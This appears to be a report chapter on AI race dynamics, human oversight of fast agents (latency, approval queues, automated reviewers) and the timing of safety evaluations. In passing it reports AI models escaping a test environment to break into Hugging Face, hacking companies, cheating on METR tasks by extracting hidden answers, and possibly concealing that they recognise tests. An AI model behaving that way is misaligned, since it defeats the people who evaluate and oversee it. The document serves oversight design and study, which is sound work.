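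A larger study, *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003), points in the same direction. Baum and Wally collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. This correlation can't establish that less careful companies perform better, since a company may be fast because it is well prepared.

Other research conflicts with this. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2005 study by Forbes in which new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive, and a case study of a company that made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt. Survival is more direct evidence about selection than sales figures are, and the Forbes result suggests selection against fast deciders. Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues surveyed 262 chief executives who had studied at Harvard Business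 School. Companies with more structured ways of making strategy tended to be larger and to add staff faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberation generally puts companies at a disadvantage in the market.

In their own study of 117 British firms, Shepherd and colleagues found that the effect of speed depended heavily on whether a firm's environment offered plenty of resources and room to grow. They argue that a firm with money and opportunities can repair a bad decision, while a firm in a harsh market may not be able to. AI developers have attracted enormous investment, so by this reasoning they can recover from commercial mistakes. But sales, profits and survival don't measure harm to anyone outside the company. A computer maker that launched the wrong machine in 1985 mostly hurt itself. The race models are about errors that mostly harm others, and none of these business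 studies measured such errors.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The data on AI developers is not as good as Hill and Stein's data on proteins, but one change is well documented. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

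Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. *Time* reported that the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

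This is adaptation, since Anthropic changed its own rule and said it did so because of its rivals. The change doesn't show how carefully Anthropic now makes decisions, because a company can drop a promise to pause without shortening its tests, and the new policy also added regular public reports on risk. We also can't determine the motive from the stated reasons, since a company that cared only about revenue could give the same ones.

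In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, which supports part of Anthropic's argument. But restraint by one lab still achieves something, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a believable commitment by one firm should slow the others. Anthropic's old pledge may never have been believable enough to have this effect, since Anthropic was free to rewrite it and did so when it became a burden.

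Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development across the industry, and the heads of several rival companies soon backed him. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that such calls could be self-interested, because common rules also free each firm from pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

### Who leaves

Selection can also happen inside a company that survives, if its more cautious people leave. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. But people who are alarmed about the future don't always leave. The newsletter also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed. Speaking for himself, he put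 the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or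 speaking out".

Five departures can't establish selection against caution without data on how often less cautious staff leave and who replaces the people who go. The accounts also contain little about haste. The dispute over the dismissals is about handling information, and a culture can be broken in many ways other than being rushed.

Still, a few departures can matter if the people held important posts, as Robinson did. The dismissed researchers also wrote that OpenAI's communications about their case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the people who stayed have also changed their behavior, which a headcount of safety staff would not show.

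### When a developer waits

Developers have sometimes held models back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The delay let OpenAI reach the public first, with ChatGPT that November, but it didn't put Anthropic out of business. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had begun offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

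In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

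The restriction lasted about two months, so Anthropic may have been able to wait without losing its lead. That fits Armstrong's model, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and the condition in Anthropic's new policy about being ahead. But this is only one case, and Epoch AI's estimate covers a single skill. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that year, but this is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because the US government had asked for the limit.

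## Setting human oversight for systems faster than people

Holding back a model is one decision, and people can take weeks over it. Once the model is in use as an agent, it may act thousands of times an hour, and whoever runs it has to settle which of those actions should wait for a person. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List every action the system is able to take, including those nobody intends it to take.
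2. Sort the actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much harm they can do.
3. Measure oversight latency, or how long it takes to stop a harmful action.
4. For each group of actions, choose approval in advance, approval per action, or watching with the power to stop.

### Listing and sorting the actions

A list drawn from the agent's job description will be too short, because an agent that may run programs can do whatever a program can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands, and users could write rules to stop it asking about particular kinds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Many of these users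 probably wanted to skip a few tedious questions and didn't realize how much they were allowing.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how soon somebody notices it. A deleted file, for example, can be recovered until its backup expires. The harm depends on how often the agent can repeat the action, since a thousand small refunds can cost more than one large one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example of such sorting. Reading and searching files needs no approval, because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also need no approval, because developers can inspect and undo them. Most other actions, such as web requests and changes outside the folder, must pass a check before they run.

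For an agent that handles customer service in an online shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Likely worst case | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding up to $50 | Only in part | Thousands of dollars in a day | Approval in advance, with a daily limit |
| Rewriting product pages | Yes, from a saved copy | Misled customers until someone notices | Watching, with the power to stop |
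| Deleting customer accounts | No | Permanent loss for customers | Approval per action |

With approval in advance, a person decides before the agent starts which actions it may take and within what limits. This design-time deliberation adds no delay later and suits frequent actions that people understand well. Approval per action suits rare, irreversible actions. Watching is enough only when the overseer can stop the agent before the damage gets too large, which can be calculated.

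### How much happens before a stop

A company can measure oversight latency most directly with a drill, in which someone plants a harmless fault without warning the staff and times how long the agent keeps acting on it. A night shift may take much longer to respond than a day shift, so the company should plan for the slow results as well as the average. The drill also tests whether the stop mechanism works, which Knight Capital's staff had to find out during a real emergency.

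The calculation is

actions before a stop = action rate × oversight latency

Suppose an agent takes 5 actions a second. Its overseer needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and another 60 to decide to stop the agent, which then stops immediately. The agent takes 5 × 90 = 450 actions in that time. If each action costs the company $20, the fault costs $9,000.

It is often more useful to work backwards from the number of wrong actions a company can tolerate. If that number is 50, the company has ten seconds to stop this agent, which is too little time for a person to notice a fault and think about it. The company can slow the agent to one action every 1.8 seconds, or install an automatic limit that halts it after 50. Training the overseer to decide in 30 seconds instead of 60 would still allow 300 wrong actions.

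This calculation assumes that every action goes wrong once the fault begins. Occasional errors are harder to notice. Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, and the overseer checks one action a minute, chosen at random, and always recognises a harmful one. On average, the overseer finds the first after 100 minutes. By then the agent has taken 30,000 actions, about 300 of them harmful. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, finding the first would take 1,000 minutes on average, and the number of harmful actions would again be about 300. Making errors rarer therefore doesn't reduce the number of harmful actions before the first discovery, but checking twice as often halves it.

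### The approver's queue

Approval per action can prevent harm altogether, but the actions have to wait their turn. For a single reviewer, the simplest model of a queue gives

average time from request to decision = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who takes three minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. When 15 requests arrive an hour, the average time from request to decision is 1/(20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes. When 19 arrive, it rises to an hour. At 20 or more, it grows without limit.

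The formula gives long-run averages under several assumptions. Requests arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. The reviewer takes them in order, without breaks, and nobody withdraws a request. Review times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every review took exactly three minutes, the averages would be 7.5 minutes and 31.5 minutes. If agents send their requests in bursts, the waits get longer.

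A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time from an hour to just under four minutes. Both reviewers would then be idle about half the time, and a manager looking for savings might cancel the second post. A cheaper remedy is for the lone reviewer to spend two minutes on each request instead of three, which can happen without anyone announcing a lower standard. That raises capacity to 30 requests an hour and brings the average down to about five and a half minutes.

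### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company, covering 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that go into the product) per engineer.

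| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

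Careful review continued, even though the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The total grew so much that the number with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully.

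The pressure came from an internal target, so the study shows how volume affects review, whether or not a rival causes that volume. This is a clear case of adaptation because the same company changed its habits.

Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such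 agents, so their habits explain part of the difference.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Fatigue should get worse during a session, while automation bias can affect even the first request. Shorter shifts therefore help with fatigue, but a rested person who trusts the machine too much still needs other evidence to check its output against.

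Anthropic had earlier reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Oversight depends on whether users stop the dangerous requests. These rates alone are little evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

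But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Automation bias may account for much of this. The setting may too, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made the automated check the default. Even so, if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would still miss more than half of them.

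People pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A company can therefore make fewer, larger approval requests, each describing what the agent will do and what can't be undone.

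The company can also repeat Anthropic's test on its own staff by planting fake dangerous requests that do nothing if approved. The share that reviewers refuse measures the safeguard better than the number of approvals on file.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

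The article sets no time limit for any of this. A system with a stop button could still take 450 harmful actions before anyone presses it, and a regulator would have to judge whether such oversight is effective. Measuring oversight latency would at least give the regulator a number to use in that judgment.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that July postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields covered by the rules for stand-alone systems. An ordinary coding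 agent will usually fall outside both groups.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define them or say how long anyone should think before a strike. It does contain two provisions about time. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask its operator before continuing. The directive also defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

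That definition implies the same calculation of harm before a stop, but gives no numbers. Once a commander has decided how much damage is unacceptable, the weapon's rate of fire and the time the operator takes to intervene determine whether the operator can prevent that damage.

The directive is less demanding where decisions are fastest. Supervised systems don't need the special senior review required for other autonomous weapons if they target equipment to defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

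The directive's wording may also have changed, so anyone who has to comply with it should check for a newer text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that month to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. A bill described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would add requirements for means of intervention, fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a weapon selected its targets. These requirements concern what an operator can do and see, and none specifies a number of seconds.

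### Limits, halts, delays and AI reviewers

Since the law leaves the timing open, whoever runs the system has to choose safeguards that work at its speed.

A preset limit caps what the agent can spend or access. It works instantly and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A limit on each action isn't enough, because 450 refunds of $50 come to $22,500, so the agent also needs a limit per hour or per day. The software that carries out the refunds should enforce both limits, since the agent may not follow an instruction. A limit can also leave the agent with no permitted way to meet its target, and the agents in Ling and colleagues' wage experiment broke the law in that situation. Designers should therefore give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as reporting that the job can't be done within the limit.

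An automatic halt stops the whole system when something looks wrong, for example when refunds reach five times their usual rate. It can detect a fault in a second instead of 30, but only if the fault affects what it measures. Staff who have to restart the agent ten times a day because of false alarms will probably raise the threshold until the halt rarely triggers. Some systems are also dangerous to stop partway through a task, such as an agent that has copied half of a customer database to a new server and switched off the old one. A company should test what its system leaves behind when it stops, and if several of its agents depend on one another, it should test stopping them together.

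A delay holds an irreversible action for a while before it takes effect. An account that the agent deletes might disappear from view at once but stay recoverable for a day. If the delay is longer than the oversight latency, an overseer can cancel every harmful action in time. If it is shorter, the number that get through is

action rate × (oversight latency − delay)

If a system takes 5 actions a second and its overseers need 90 seconds to step in, 450 actions take effect before they can stop it. Delaying each action by 60 seconds reduces that to 150. The delay is useless if nobody looks at the waiting actions, and harmful when an action is urgent, such as blocking a stolen bank card. Blocking a card is easy to reverse, though, so sorting actions by reversibility and delaying only those that are hard to undo avoids most such conflicts.

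The remaining option is to have an AI model review the actions and leave the hard cases to people. In Anthropic's design, a quick filter gives each action a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. Actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons before deciding. When the system blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

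The quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a pull request may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

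Sending even a small share of actions to people can overwhelm them. An agent that takes 5 actions a second takes 18,000 an hour. If the AI reviewer passed on 0.4% of them, 72 requests an hour would reach a person who can handle 20. The reviewer could pass on no more than 15 an hour, or about one action in 1,200, to keep the average wait at 12 minutes. Anthropic's system reduces this load by returning most blocked actions to the agent.

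Cases that an AI reviewer wrongly approves never reach a person, so someone also has to check a random sample of approved actions. The earlier sampling calculation shows how often to do this.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, finds no support for the idea that AI reviewers eliminate the problem of review volume. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to review. In the survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention, the use that would direct people to the hard cases.

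### Will a rival without approvals win?

A company may accept all this and still object that its competitors will drop their approvals and take its customers. Some evidence supports this objection. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who let the automated check replace their own approvals produced about 25% more pull requests. The most productive people may have been the first to switch, so the check may not have caused the whole difference.

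The four questions about rewards for haste help to separate the approvals that cost business from those that don't. Many actions aren't part of any race. No rival gains a customer because a shop takes an hour to delete an account. When being first does matter, the company needs to know how much the approver's thought improves the decision, and how much value is lost while the action waits. Approval per action pays for itself when

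chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors the approver catches

is greater than the value lost by waiting plus the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent sends price quotes that earn $10 each on average. Waiting for approval loses half of the customers to quicker rivals, which costs $5 a quote, and each review costs $3. One quote in a hundred contains an error. If the approver catches half of the errors, approval pays only when an error costs more than $1,600. If the approver catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about $5,900.

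A wrong price on a small order costs far less than $5,900, so the company should approve a price list in advance and let the agent answer at once. A mistake in a ten-year supply contract could cost far more, and few customers would sign one with whoever replied first, so the company can require approval for these contracts and lose hardly any business.

If a human approval step catches only one error in seven, a careful company that keeps it is only slightly better protected than a rival that drops it. The careful company would do better to improve the step, or to focus the reviewer's time on the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

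The objection is strongest when other people bear the harm from a company's errors. If the company pays for only a tenth of that harm, an error has to do ten times as much damage before requiring approval saves the company money, and a rival that ignores the rest of the harm can undercut a company that takes it into account. The careful company can still use preset limits and automatic halts, which take almost no time in ordinary operation. But if preventing the harm requires slow human judgement on every action, the company may lose customers unless its rivals have to provide that judgement too.

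## Running safety evaluations when release dates press

When people can't check an agent's actions as it takes them, more depends on what its developer finds out beforehand. A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do or tends to do. Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release, so a fixed release date leaves them little time to test it.

### How long testers get

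In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources blamed the hurry on competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

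The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. They said that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that its developers are still changing, and that it had run its most demanding tests for biological misuse only on older, weaker models. Those tests involve fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specialised data, to find out what a determined user could get from it.

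OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Both accounts could be true if the assessors had the final candidates for only a few days.

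OpenAI may have lost less testing than the drop from six months to days suggests, since a week of automated tests can include more runs than months of manual work. But if the sources are right about the motive, the drop is direct evidence that OpenAI adapted to racing pressure.

Similar complaints appeared in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Some testers reported having days instead of weeks to test a model. Many also had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, attributed both problems to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

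METR's published test periods are somewhat longer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before release and used five tasks. METR (2026) also had 10 business days for Claude Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. Because these periods cover only one evaluator's access, and Anthropic's own testing may have taken longer, we can't use them to confirm or refute what the testers told Axios.

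### What more computers cannot shorten

An evaluation takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Extra computers help only with steps that can run at the same time.

| Part of the evaluation | Does more computing shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Repeating a test many times | Yes, until every run has its own copy of the model |
| One long task | No, unless the model itself runs faster |
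| A trial with human experts or novices | No, because people need time to learn and work |
| Reading transcripts of what the model did | Partly, if AI can do some of the reading reliably |
| Fixing a fault and testing again | Only the testing |

Suppose a developer runs an 8-hour task 900 times on 100 copies of a model, which takes three days. Reading each transcript takes 20 minutes, so five people who each read for six hours a day need ten working days, or two weeks. They find a fault, engineers take a week to fix it, and the team repeats the runs and the reading. The evaluation takes 41 days. With 900 copies, each set of runs would finish in 8 hours, but the evaluation would still take almost 36 days.

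A developer with only one week could therefore complete every run and skip most of the thinking about the results. AI can help with the reading, but the developer has to check how well it does. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

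Tests also take time to build. METR (2026) chose a minimal set of tasks meant to give a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well on these to provide a limit, and METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

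Hard tests can also be expensive. The head of one testing company told Axios that a tougher cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A developer can build and pay for such tests long before a model is ready, which is another use of deliberating at design time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each run with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

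(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. With 100 copies running in parallel, an 8-hour task can be run 300 times a day.

| Length of test | Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
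|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 7 days | 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 60 days | 18,000 | 0.017% | 170 |

A developer can get the 60-day result in three days by running 2,000 copies. An outside tester whose connection allows only ten copies gets 90 runs and a bound of 3.3% in that time. Giving testers more computing power can therefore make up for the runs lost to a short test period.

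The formula requires independent runs, and repeated runs of one task are often alike. Suppose the 900 runs consist of 30 tasks with 30 runs each, and a model that fails a task once fails it every time. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%. For less extreme cases, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

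Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 runs per task and a ρ of only 0.1, the 900 runs give about as much information as 230 independent runs, and the bound rises to 1.3%. Adding tasks lowers the bound much more than repeating the same tasks.

The bound is also weaker if the model recognises tests. If it recognises 90% of the 900 runs and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 90 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound is 3.3% again. If it recognises every test, more runs add no evidence about its behaviour in use.

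It is hard to measure how often this happens. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them just as often without mentioning them.

The count of failures also depends on the scoring. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s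 Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). If the scorer in a safety test misses half of the failures, the upper bound doubles.

Retesting until no failures appear is a subtler mistake. If a model's true failure rate is 0.33%, a set of 900 runs will have no failures only 5% of the time. But if the developer makes ten changes that don't affect the failure rate and repeats the 900 runs after each, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one set with no failures. A developer can avoid this mistake by using one set of tasks to fix the fault and another, which the engineers have not seen, to confirm the repair.

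The bound applies to a typical mix of tasks, but someone who wants to misuse the model will search for the one request in ten thousand that works. Tests for misuse therefore need people who search just as hard.

### Testing the system people will use

Developers should test a model with the thinking budget, deadlines and rivals it will have in use, because even a large and honest test can mislead if those conditions differ. GPT-5's scores on Gaia2's timed tasks showed that results from tests with unlimited time may not hold under time limits, and PropensityBench suggests that results from tests without pressure may not hold under pressure.

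A team testing a shopping agent could give it the same thinking budget it will have with customers, let the stock change while it reasons, and add other agents that try to buy the same item. The team could also make the permitted route fail as often as the company expects from its records. METR believes that prompts in the testing setup can affect how often a model cheats, so the team should also use the finished product's instructions.

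The GPT-4o system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, describes an older precedent for testing the product itself. More than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, using an internal tool in the first three phases and the full iPhone app in the last.

The developer should test everyday conduct at the normal thinking budget, but should test for dangerous abilities at the largest budget anyone could use. A customer's agent may have only ten seconds to think, while someone planning a cyberattack may pay for hours of reasoning.

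Each added test condition leaves fewer runs for each combination. Three thinking budgets, with and without a deadline, and with and without rivals, make 12 combinations. Dividing 900 runs equally gives each combination 75, and if none of those 75 runs fails, the upper bound on that combination's failure rate is still about 4%. A developer short of time can test fewer combinations thoroughly and offer customers only those.

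A company's internal use of a model also counts as use. Gioino reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models also lacked the monitoring that its public versions have when they hacked three companies during tests. Alan Chan said that, judging from such incidents, published evaluations may not have represented the settings in which the models actually ran.

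Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, more time before the public release would not have helped. Tests of whether a model will break out of its environment have to come before employees give it access to anything valuable.

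### When the next model arrives sooner

An evaluation also loses value as newer models replace the one it covered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how fast this happens. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

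METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research.

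At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic makes as much progress during a 60-day evaluation as it used to make in 114 days. To span the same amount of progress as before, the evaluation would have to finish in 32 days. Faster progress makes each result go out of date sooner. It also increases the pressure to shorten tests, because a developer that waits 60 days falls further behind a rival improving at this rate. AI may also speed up building tests and reading transcripts, but it won't make a human trial twice as fast.

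These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.1, the 60 days would bring only as much progress as 66 days did at the earlier pace. Better scores on tasks with clear answers also don't translate directly into greater danger.

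Delays in publishing are easier to measure. METR (2026) completed its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. By then METR had learned more from its work inside Anthropic, and it referred readers to the newer assessment from that work.

Warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and covered models from mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

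Evaluators can keep up by testing on a schedule instead of waiting for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to the most capable models they had internally during a set four-week period. A company can't shorten such a test by moving a launch earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can start while a model is still in training, so the slow steps don't all fall in the last two weeks before release. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team had six members, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

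Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Racing pressure thus also limits what outsiders can check, although METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected the evidence.

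OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

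The assessors accepted several limits on publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, that includes at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about such models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

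This last restriction covers the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an internal model, the committee will know, but the public and rivals with similar models may not.

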